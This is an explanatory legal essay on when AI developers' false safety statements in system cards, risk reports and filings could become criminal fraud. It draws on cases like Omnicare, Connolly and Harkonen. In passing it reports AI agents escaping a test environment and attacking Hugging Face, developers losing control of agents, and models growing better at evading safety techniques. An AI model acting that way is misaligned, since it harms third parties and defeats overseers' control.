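# When Misstatements About an AI System's Safety Become Criminal Fraud

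## What AI companies say about safety, and the laws against lying about it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish a good deal about how safe their systems are. A safety statement is any claim to the public, customers or a regulator about an AI system's risks, its test results or the precautions its developer takes. A capability claim is about what the system can do. Investors, customers and governments act on both, and they can often go to court if they find that a developer has misled them. These cases are nearly always civil, and the developer may have to pay money or change its practices, but a false statement is sometimes also a crime.

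The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no general federal crime of lying about AI safety. Federal prosecutors would have to use older laws against fraud and against deceiving the government. The best known is the wire fraud law, which prohibits using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. To convict someone under it, prosecutors must prove that the person told a lie or a misleading half-truth capable of influencing whoever heard it, and that the person meant to deceive and was seeking money or property. A false safety statement can do a great deal of damage without meeting all of these requirements.

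### Six kinds of safety statement

Developers publish a system card with a model to describe the model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model in two versions. Fable is for general use, and Anthropic writes that additional safeguards prevent it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A business choosing a model for its staff may rely on that claim, as may an official worried about bioweapons. The claim is also specific enough for outsiders to test.

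A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given risk levels. Much of it is therefore a promise about future conduct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, includes rules for the company's risk reports and for choosing their outside reviewers. On a page about its commitments, Anthropic describes this policy as voluntary and names a separate document as its compliance framework for SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. The likely readers of both documents include regulators, legislators and watchdog groups. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments in releasing a new coding model. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and bars them from making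 misleading statements about compliance.

In a risk report, a developer looks back over a period and assesses how dangerous its models are. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic's second report was 186 pages long and covered February to July. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk and disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which automatically screen for dangerous requests. If Anthropic had not noticed the gap, as it says, its safety assessment turned out to be wrong without anyone lying. Such reports are mainly for outside evaluators and governments, since few others have the time or expertise to check them.

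Investors rely on securities filings. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share sales, before it first offers stock to the public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages concern risks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In the filing, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity, that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". These are startling warnings for a prospectus, yet the commentator Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". It is hard to call a warning of this sort false because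 a reader can find it both alarming and too mild.

Marketing claims address everyone, including people who will never read a system card. The Florida Attorney General, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put a harmful chatbot on the market while falsely assuring users that it was safe. Reports to regulators have the smallest audience, and perhaps the one that depends on them most, because officials often have no other way to learn what happened inside a company. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

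### From bad publicity to a civil judgment

The mildest consequence of a doubtful safety statement is a loss of reputation. In its first risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined that section along with non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Inadequate support is very different from a lie, and no court was involved. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and a correction is often all that follows from such a finding.

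Private parties can also sue. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint by one individual, includes counts of failure to warn and unfair competition. In November, four non-profit organisations jointly sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The title of their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), indicates that they want a court order and not damages. Investors have a stronger tool, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue the company over a materially false registration statement without proving that anyone intended to mislead them.

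Government agencies can also bring civil cases, and they can demand documents before deciding whether to do so. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas covered marketing materials and internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). PBS reported that several states were jointly investigating OpenAI as the company prepared to sell shares. Delaware's Department of Justice, a state agency separate from the federal Justice Department, has also served a subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

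Two of these state inquiries have led to lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its civil claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, and PPC Land puts the possible penalties at up to $10,000 per violation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in San Francisco on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). His case grew out of an incident in July, when OpenAI agents that should have stayed inside a test environment attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state says OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the suit as being about both deceptive safety claims and dangerous models.

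### What changes when the case is criminal

All of these laws are civil. In most civil cases, the plaintiff wins by showing that its account is more likely than not to be true. A criminal prosecutor has to prove every part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt to a unanimous jury. Evidence that would easily win a consumer case can therefore be far too weak for a criminal one.

The speaker's state of mind also matters much more in criminal law. Under California's unfair competition law, a claim can be unlawful if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. Criminal law mostly exempts honest mistakes. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that most ordinary crimes require that the defendant acted knowingly, and some require that the defendant also knew the act was unlawful. Knowledge is difficult to prove in a large company, where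 the person who writes a blog post may not know that a test failed, and the engineer who does know may never see the post.

Anyone with a plausible claim and a lawyer can file a civil suit, but only a prosecutor can bring federal criminal charges. For a serious offence, the prosecutor must normally obtain an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should bring charges only when they expect the admissible evidence to be enough for a conviction, and they can decline a case without explaining why.

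Only individuals can go to prison, but a company can also be guilty of a crime that an employee committed in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company may face fines and court supervision, or negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company pays, cooperates and reforms.

The federal offences most likely to fit a false safety statement are these:

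| Offence | What it covers | Maximum penalty for an individual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | Using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception | 20 years in prison; 30 years and a $1 million fine if the scheme affects a financial institution |
| Criminal securities fraud (18 U.S.C. 1348; 15 U.S.C. 78ff) | Deceiving people in connection with buying or selling shares or other investments | 25 years under the first statute; 20 years and a $5 million fine under the second |
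| False statements to the government (18 U.S.C. 1001) | Knowingly lying about, or concealing, an important fact in a matter before the federal government | 5 years in most cases |
| Falsifying records (18 U.S.C. 1519) | Altering, destroying or faking records in order to obstruct a federal investigation or other federal matter | 20 years |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States (18 U.S.C. 371) | Agreeing with others to obstruct the work of a federal agency by deceit, with at least one step to carry out the plan | 5 years |

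Where the table gives no fine, the general maximum for an individual is $250,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is greater. Judges seldom impose the maximum prison term. In fraud cases the sentence depends heavily on how much money the victims lost, which may be hard to apply to a lie about safety that has not yet cost anyone money.

The last three offences in the table protect the work of government and do not require the speaker to have sought money. Whether they apply to a developer depends partly on whom it lied to. A knowing lie to the FTC in response to its subpoena could be a federal crime under section 1001. The same lie to California's attorney general would normally fall outside that section, which covers only matters within federal jurisdiction, and state law would apply instead.

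The cover page of Anthropic's S-1 warns that "any representation to the contrary is a criminal offense". This warning makes it a crime to claim that the SEC has approved the shares or vouched for the prospectus, because the SEC has done neither. A separate provision, section 24 of the Securities Act, makes it a crime to wilfully put a materially false statement in a registration statement, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

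### The position in December 2026

As of 6 December 2026, there are no public reports of a federal or state prosecutor charging an AI developer or its staff over a safety statement about a general-purpose model. Grand juries work in secret, so an investigation could be under way without the public knowing.

Prosecutors have brought AI-related fraud cases over claims about things other than safety. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan brought a case over a capability claim, charging Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with telling investors that AI completed purchases that, they allege, human contractors were making by hand. A year later federal prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed a ten-count indictment of the former chief executive and former finance chief of iLearningEngines, which sold itself as an AI education company. The law firm Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution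 Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes a conventional accounting fraud. The company reported revenue of about $421 million for 2023, and prosecutors say that at least 90 per cent of it came from sham customers and contracts. The Justice Department's press release emphasized investors' excitement about AI, but none of the charges depended on how the technology worked or whether it was safe.

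The closest thing to a criminal case against the developer of a general-purpose model is in Florida. On 21 April 2026, Attorney General Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT bore responsibility for a fatal shooting at Florida State University (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). The state filed a civil suit in June, and by late September it was using that suit to try to stop OpenAI's development work (WFSU, 2026, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*). Earlier that month, Uthmeier had said he would push for new laws with criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid crimes (WFSU, 2026, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*). This suggests he may not be confident that existing law covers such cases.

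### Lying about a model and answering for what it does

The Florida investigation is about whether a developer is criminally responsible for harm its system causes. News coverage often confuses this with fraud, which is a separate area of law and concerns whether the developer deceived people about the system. A company can be guilty of wire fraud even if its model never hurts anyone, because the crime is complete once someone uses electronic communications to carry out a scheme to defraud, whether or not the victim falls for it. A company might also be reckless with a dangerous system without making any false statements about it.

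Prosecutors have found it hard to win the second kind of case against the makers of a technology. Just Security gives the example of the Ford Pinto, a car with a vulnerable fuel tank. After three people died in a Pinto fire, Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that executives knew of the defect and chose to save money rather than fix it. The jury acquitted Ford. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. If a user commits a crime with the product's help, the maker is guilty as an accomplice only if it intended to assist. The federal government charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial.

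California's civil suit against OpenAI concerns both deception and danger. Bonta accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public", and he relies on the unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, which is aimed at the danger itself. If a criminal case followed, the two accusations would probably fare differently. Just Security observes that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers from liability for harm, since it is difficult to show that they knew what the model would do. That defence is much weaker against an accusation of lying, because a developer can know whether it was monitoring its agents when it told the public that it was, even if it could not predict their behaviour.

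## When a safety statement counts as false

A prosecutor who accuses a developer of lying about safety must first show that the statement was untrue or misleading. Whether anyone at the company knew this is a separate question. No court has yet decided whether a system card was false or misleading, so the guidance comes from cases about other businesses, including a pharmacy company, a bank, a drug maker and a robotaxi firm. Many of those cases are civil, but civil and criminal courts judge falsity in much the same way. The higher criminal standard of proof makes close cases harder for the prosecution.

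The court first works out exactly what the speaker claimed. It then decides whether the claim is a fact, an opinion, an estimate or puffery, which is vague praise that the law assumes no reasonable person relies on. Next it compares the claim with what was true when the speaker made it. Even a true claim may mislead because of what the speaker left out, so the court looks for omissions last.

Developers put sentences like this invented one in system cards: "Our rigorous testing before release showed that the model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons, and we believe the remaining risk of a catastrophe is below one in a thousand."

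### Finding the claim

That sentence contains at least five claims, and each could be true or false independently of the others.

| Words | Kind of claim | What would make it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "rigorous" | Puffery | Probably nothing, unless the context gives the word a definite meaning |
| "testing before release" | Fact | The developer ran no tests, or ran them afterwards |
| "refuses 99 per cent of requests" | Fact, inferred from test data | The tests gave another figure, or could not support a claim about requests in general |
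| "we believe" | Opinion | The developer did not believe it |
| "below one in a thousand" | Estimate | The developer's own estimate was higher, or no honest method could produce the figure |

The 99 per cent figure is the hardest to interpret. It might cover only 500 questions that the developer's staff wrote in English and put to the model once each, but a reader might think it covers anything a determined person could type. In a civil case the court asks what a reasonable reader would have understood, whereas in a criminal case ambiguity tends to help the defendant. In *United States v. Migliaccio* (1994), a fraud case about medical bills, a federal appeals court held that prosecutors must rule out any reasonable reading that would make the statement true.

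Words such as "all", "every" and "fully" can make a safety claim too broad, and Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, advise companies to look for them in what they tell investors. They imagine a developer whose transparency report describes an incident-reporting system for one family of models. If the chief executive then tells investors that the company has such a system for everything its customers build on those models, the report is evidence that the claim is too broad.

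### Vague praise and testable claims

Calling a system's testing "rigorous" would probably never support a fraud charge, because there is no agreed amount of testing that counts as rigorous. More specific claims are easier to check, and two recent civil cases show how specific judges expect a claim to be.

In December 2020 the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in a product made by SolarWinds, a company that makes software for managing computer networks. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud in 2023, and Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case on 18 July 2024. The only claims to survive concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk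 Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* explains that the statement described the company's access controls and password policy as strong, while internal communications and presentations suggested otherwise. The judge dismissed the claims about general assurances in blogs and podcasts because he considered those assurances "corporate puffery".

SolarWinds wrote the Security Statement for customers and argued that it therefore could not have deceived investors. The judge disagreed, according to Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds*, because anyone could read the page and it stayed online after the company sold shares to the public. So a developer could not expect to escape a securities case by saying that it wrote its system card for users.

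The SEC dropped the case on 20 November 2025, before a verdict, and gave up the right to bring it again. The ruling, which alarmed many security officers, had decided only that the SEC's allegations would amount to fraud if proven, and nobody ever established that the Security Statement was false.

In *Shamoon v. GM*, shareholders sued over statements about Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) owned. According to Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026), they objected to Cruise's descriptions of its cars as "fully autonomous," "fully driverless" and "truly driverless," and to its claim that the cars had reached "Level 4 autonomy." Cruise argued that "fully driverless" and "Level 4" meant the same thing, but in March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar held that they did not. She found that reasonable investors would take "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety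 driver sat in the car, which was true. An SAE International engineering standard defines a "Level 4" car as one that can do all the driving under set conditions without needing a person to take over. The judge could measure Cruise's cars against that definition, so the Level 4 claim went forward.

The company's chief executive had also spoken of cars operating with "the human out of the loop". The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes that the claim based on this phrase also survived, because an investor could plausibly take it to mean that no human had any part in operating the cars, and the defendants did not dispute that humans were involved. The judge dismissed the claim based on "fully driverless", though that phrase probably sounds like the bigger boast to an ordinary reader.

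This ruling was also preliminary. In February 2026 the judge released GM and its executives from the case because the statements still at issue came from Cruise's former chief, as Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reported. By June the investors were asking her to let them sue as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*.

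AI has few standards as settled as the SAE's levels, so if a system card calls a model "aligned", a court has no agreed definition to apply. A developer can supply a definition by announcing that a model meets a named level in its own safety framework and describing what the level requires. Pao and his colleagues conclude that companies are safer using plain, non-technical language that can't be measured against a definition. This is sensible advice for a client, but the public would learn less from a system card that followed it.

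### Opinions that are wrong and opinions that are lies

The second half of the invented sentence begins with "we believe". The leading case on those words is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later accused the company of taking kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under section 11 of the Securities Act, which does not require proof of intent, and said expressly that they were not alleging fraud.

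The Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor has just released a better one, she has misstated a fact, even if she did not know about it. If she instead says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, and she does believe it, her statement is still true.

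An opinion can still be false or misleading in three ways. First, the speaker may not hold it, in which case she has lied about a fact, her own belief. Second, it may contain a false statement of fact. Kagan's executive might believe that her televisions are the best "because we use a patented technology" when the company has no such technology. Third, it may imply a basis that the speaker lacks. When a company says in a formal document that it believes its conduct is lawful, readers will expect it to have made a proper legal inquiry, so the statement may mislead them if the company never asked a lawyer or if its lawyers advised the opposite.

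The U.S. Supreme Court did not require a company to mention every doubt. It gave the example of six senior lawyers approving a practice while one junior lawyer had reservations, and said that leaving out the junior lawyer's view would not make the company's opinion misleading. Similarly, if one tester out of seven thinks a model is too dangerous to release, the developer can probably still write that it believes the risk is low without mentioning him. But if all its biosecurity specialists think the model is too dangerous and the developer overruled them for commercial reasons, the same statement would badly mislead readers about its basis.

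A company can protect itself most easily by explaining the basis of its opinion or saying how tentative the opinion is. Readers can then judge it for themselves, as METR did with Anthropic's first risk report.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the majority on the first two ways of lying with an opinion but thought that it otherwise went too far. In his view, people who hear an expert's opinion assume that the expert did as much research as the expert considered adequate, which may be less than they would have wanted. At common law, he wrote, a speaker who honestly disagreed with the listener about how much research was enough had not committed fraud unless the speaker intended to deceive. Kagan answered that section 11 had abolished the need for intent. Prosecutors must prove intent in a criminal fraud case, so her answer does not apply there, and Scalia's account is probably the better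 guide to a developer's risk of criminal liability.

### Estimates and the LIBOR convictions

A figure such as "one in a thousand" may be no easier to check than "low" if there is no single correct figure to compare it with. The federal appeals court in New York faced this problem in *United States v. Connolly* (2022, available on Justia), a case about the London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR. For decades this benchmark set the interest on an enormous number of loans and financial contracts. It was based on daily estimates by 16 banks. Each bank had to give "the rate at which [the Bank] could borrow funds", according to Arnold & Porter's *Second Circuit Nixes Traders' Convictions for False LIBOR Statements*.

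Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black worked on the trading side of Deutsche Bank, which made or lost money when LIBOR moved. Prosecutors showed that traders had asked the colleagues who prepared the bank's LIBOR estimates to nudge them up or down, and in 2018 a jury convicted both men of wire fraud and conspiracy. The appeals court reversed the convictions in January 2022 because there was not enough evidence that the estimates were false. The government had assumed that each day had one true rate, which the bank's internal pricing program produced. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit's Reversal of Convictions in U.S. v. Connolly* describes evidence that loans made on the same day could carry different rates. The instructions required each bank to estimate the rate at which it could borrow, and prosecutors never proved that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted.

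If the bank could have borrowed at the rate it gave, its answer was true, even if the traders' motive for choosing that rate was self-interested. The legal site LexBlog quotes the court as saying that the fraud statutes are "not catch-all laws" against every kind of dishonourable conduct.

A stated probability of catastrophe is even harder to prove false. Borrowing rates can at least be compared with real loans, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and events will seldom settle the matter. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year at one in a thousand and a critic puts it at one in ten, a year without one is 99.9 per cent likely on the developer's estimate and 90 per cent likely on the critic's, so it would hardly help a jury choose between them. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the critic's estimate, but it would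 not prove that the developer had misreported its own.

Prosecutors would do better to look at how the developer arrived at the figure. Suppose the system card gives one in a thousand, but a memo to the board, written the same week by the same people, gives one in twenty. The public figure then misstates what the company believed, and *Omnicare* covers that case directly. The developer's description of its method can also be false. If it presents the number as the median answer of thirty experts, it must have asked thirty experts and reported the median.

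How far *Connolly* would protect a developer also depends on the wording of the claim. Suppose several defensible methods give answers between one in a thousand and one in fifty, and the company publishes the lowest because a launch is coming. If it calls the figure "an estimate", it is in much the same position as Deutsche Bank, but calling it "our best estimate" would be a lie, because the company does not believe this figure is better than the others.

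English law puts more weight on whether the estimate was sincere. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, another trader in the LIBOR affair, because the trial judge had in effect told the jury that a rate influenced by trading advantage could not be a genuine estimate. The court held that the jury should have decided from the evidence whether the estimate was genuine. An English jury could in principle have convicted Hayes for submitting a rate that the bank did not honestly believe in, whereas the American court required proof that the bank could not have obtained the rate.

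### What was true at the time

Courts compare a statement with the facts on the day the speaker made it. If a developer reports in March that no tester has got past its safeguards, and someone does so in April, the March report was still true. Likewise, a claim that was false in March remains false even if the company fixes the problem in April.

This test does not depend on whether the speaker was honest. If a developer had a gap in a classifier, as Anthropic did, and said publicly during that time that the classifier screened every request, the statement would have been false when it was made, even if no one had noticed the gap. Likewise, Kagan's executive in *Omnicare* misstated a fact about her televisions "however innocently".

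A web page complicates the question of timing because people keep reading it. Companies generally have no duty to update an old report about a particular date. But if a developer learns that a present-tense claim on its website, such as "we monitor all our agents", has stopped being true and leaves it up, prosecutors could argue that the developer is repeating the claim to each new reader. The SolarWinds page was written in the present tense. The argument would be much weaker for a system card that carries a date and describes one version of a model.

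A promise is different because there is nothing yet to compare it with. Whether a developer lied by promising to pause training at some level of risk depends on what it intended when it made the promise.

### Silence and half-truths

A claim can pass all these checks and still be a half-truth, which is literally true but misleading because of what the speaker leaves out. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from simple silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary rented out storage tanks, many of them for a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3 per cent. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5 per cent from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly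 because the market for that oil had declined, and its shares fell by about 41 per cent.

An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against securities fraud, which prosecutors also use in criminal cases. Moab argued that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the risk. The justices held unanimously that failing to make a required disclosure does not by itself violate the part of the rule Moab relied on, which prohibits false statements and omissions that make other statements misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared the difference between silence and a half-truth to the difference between a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake and one who tells them he had dessert.

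Suppose a system card has no section on cyberattacks, although the developer tested for them and got worrying results. That is probably a pure omission, which Rule 10b-5(b) does not cover, unless something else in the card implies that the tests went well. Now suppose the developer reports the 99 per cent refusal rate but leaves out that the model answered most of the same questions when testers phrased them as a short story. The developer has chosen to speak about refusals, and a reader would want to know about the short-story results before relying on the figure. The Court in *Macquarie* expressly declined to decide when a statement misleads as a half-truth, so lower courts still have to draw the line between these examples.

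The rule for registration statements is stricter. Section 11 covers the omission of a fact that the law requires, even if the omission does not make anything else in the document misleading. A developer selling shares to the public can be liable to investors for an omission that would not support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b). This probably helps explain why the risk section in Anthropic's filing is so long.

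Some criminal laws do not cover half-truths. Patrick Daley Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, took out three loans totalling $219,000 from a bank that later failed. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, took over collecting the debt, he told its representatives that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of one of the loans. According to The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States* (2025), he was convicted under 18 U.S.C. 1014, which prohibits knowingly making false statements to influence the FDIC. He served four months in prison.

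In March 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the ruling that had upheld Thompson's conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that some misleading statements are true and that the statute uses only the word "false", according to ABA Journal's *Merely misleading statements aren’t illegal under false statements law, Supreme Court says*. In one of his examples, a tennis player says that she won a championship when her opponent had forfeited. Her statement is true, though people will imagine a hard-fought match. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether Thompson's own statement was false. Context could matter a good deal here, because "I borrowed $110,000" is true as an account of one loan but false as an answer to how much he had borrowed altogether.

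The fraud statutes cover more because their wording is broader. Wire fraud covers schemes to defraud and "false or fraudulent" representations, and courts give those words their common-law meaning, which includes half-truths. Rule 10b-5 expressly covers misleading omissions. If the developer in the refusal example had made its claim to win customers, Thompson's defence would not help, because a prosecutor could concede that the 99 per cent figure was accurate and still charge the developer with deceiving people.

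A developer's statements to a federal agency may fall somewhere in between. Section 1001, the general law against lying to the federal government, forbids "fraudulent" statements as well as false ones, and a separate clause forbids concealing an important fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". Courts usually require proof of a legal duty to disclose before they apply the concealment clause. Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements From False Statement Liability* predicts that the decision will affect cases under similar criminal laws, so defendants will probably try the argument under Section 1001 too.

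### The Harkonen case

Statements are hardest to classify when every number is right and the dispute is over what the numbers show. The best-known American prosecution of this kind concerned a press release about a drug trial. W. Scott Harkonen, a doctor, was chief executive of InterMune, which sold the drug Actimmune. Regulators had approved Actimmune for two rare diseases, but most of the company's sales were for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs for which it was not approved. A year's treatment cost about $50,000 per patient, according to Medindia's *Former InterMune CEO W Scott Harkonen Indicted for Wire Fraud*.

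InterMune tested the drug against the lung disease in a trial of 330 patients. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how long patients lived without their disease getting worse, and on this the drug showed no statistically significant advantage over a placebo. Fewer patients died on the drug (16 of 162, against 28 of 168 on the placebo), but if the drug had no effect, a difference that size could arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent cut-off in medicine. The company then looked at patients whose disease was mild to moderate when they joined. In that group, 6 of 126 had died on the drug and 21 of 128 on the placebo. The death rate was about 70 per cent lower on the drug, a difference that easily met the usual cut-off.

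Looking for such a group after seeing the results, known as post-hoc subgroup analysis, can suggest ideas for the next trial but proves little, because if you divide patients in enough ways, some group will seem to benefit by luck. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told InterMune that the data were not sufficient to support using the drug for this disease, according to LexBlog's *A Press Release Cautionary Tale* (2013). The company nonetheless said in a press release on 28 August 2002 that the trial demonstrated a survival benefit, and that Actimmune reduced deaths by 70 per cent in patients with mild to moderate disease.

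Prosecutors argued that the release presented a tentative finding as a demonstrated one and did not tell readers that the company had picked out the group afterwards. They did not accuse Harkonen of inventing data. The jury also heard evidence that he had talked of cutting up the data until he got the result he wanted. After a seven-week trial in 2009, it convicted him of wire fraud and acquitted him of misbranding the drug, according to Green and Associates' *Former Biotech CEO Convicted Of Wire Fraud Related To Press Release* (2009). In April 2011 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, with six months of home confinement, and a $20,000 fine. The government also excluded him from federal health programmes for five years, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Conviction and Sentence in InterMune Pharmaceutical Marketing Fraud Case* (2013).

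The conviction worried many scientists, and the epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman and Timothy Lash were among those who supported Harkonen in the Supreme Court. Critics of the verdict argued that the 5 per cent cut-off is a convention that cannot separate true conclusions from false ones, and that researchers constantly draw conclusions from subgroups that others dispute. The drug industry's association, PhRMA (2013), told the appeals court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents the government from treating "reasonably debatable" readings of data as wire fraud. It also objected that the jury could convict Harkonen without considering whether reasonable scientists might have agreed with him.

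The appeals court upheld Harkonen's conviction in March 2013. Because the First Amendment does not protect fraud, the court asked only whether the evidence supported the jury's finding of fraud. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal that December. He later challenged the conviction again, blaming his lawyers for not presenting their own statistical evidence, and lost. Mealey's (2017) reports that the court found he and his counsel had voluntarily chosen not to call their biostatistician. The jury therefore heard no defence expert defend the press release, so the case is a poor test of whether a truly debatable reading can be a crime. The appeals court's opinion is also unpublished and does not bind later courts.

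President Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021. A Delaware judge later ruled that the pardon does not erase the conviction, according to Mealey's *Presidential Pardon Doesn't Erase Drug Exec Harkonen's Wire Fraud Conviction*. InterMune tested the drug again on 826 patients with mild to moderate disease. It stopped the trial in 2007, when 15 per cent of the patients taking the drug had died, against 13 per cent of those on the placebo. The 2002 claim was almost certainly wrong, but the later result could not show what Harkonen knew when he made it.

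A developer writing up an evaluation can easily do what InterMune did. Suppose it plans to treat a model as dangerous if it solves at least half of 40 tasks related to biological weapons, and the model solves 22. Staff then review the tasks and decide that six of the solved ones were badly designed. Without those six, the score is 16 out of 34, or 47 per cent, and the system card reports that the model tested below the threshold. The arithmetic is correct, and the six tasks may really have been bad. But readers will assume that the developer settled on the tasks before it saw the score, and would probably trust the result less if they knew otherwise.

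A prosecutor would find it harder to prove that developer's claim false than InterMune's. Drug trials have protocols that fix the main measure in advance, and statisticians broadly agree on why that matters. AI evaluations have no comparable rules that everyone accepts, and removing a broken question is often right. The prosecutor would look for evidence like that in Harkonen's case, such as an outside expert who had warned the company or a message about getting the score down. The developer could avoid most of the danger by stating in one sentence on the card that it dropped six tasks after seeing the results and that the model had originally scored 55 per cent.

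## Why a lie must matter to someone and aim at money or property

An executive can knowingly publish a false safety statement without committing wire fraud. Prosecutors must also prove that the lie was material, meaning it could have influenced the person who received it, and that the executive used it to try to obtain money or property. A lie about catastrophic risk may well not meet the money-or-property requirement, because its purpose may be to calm the public or keep a regulator away.

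### What makes a lie material

Wire fraud requires a material lie, meaning one that could influence its target, although the word "material" does not appear in the statute. The requirement comes from the Supreme Court's *Neder v. United States* (1999), the case of a man who had obtained real estate loans by fraud. Congress had taken the word "defraud" from the common law, where fraud had always meant lying about something that mattered, and the Court presumed that Congress meant to keep that meaning. It rejected the government's argument that, because Congress had made it a crime to devise a dishonest scheme, even a lie that could never have influenced its target should count.

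The government was partly right, though. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone relied on the lie or lost money through it, because the crime is the scheme itself. Under the Seventh Circuit's *Definition of Material*, a model instruction for federal juries in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, the falsehood need only have been capable of influencing the decision of the person it was meant for. A developer that sent a customer a false test report could not defend itself by showing that the customer never opened it.

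A footnote in *Neder* quotes the Restatement of Torts, a standard legal reference work, which gives two ways for a falsehood to be material. Either a reasonable person would consider it important in deciding what to do, or the speaker knows, or has reason to know, that this listener would. Most people who buy a chatbot subscription may not care how the model answers questions about anthrax. But if a hospital's purchasing committee has asked about it in writing, the developer can hardly claim that the answer was trivial. Both definitions assume that the listener has a decision to make. Investors and customers nearly always do, but someone who reads a reassuring interview may not.

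### Lies about the bargain

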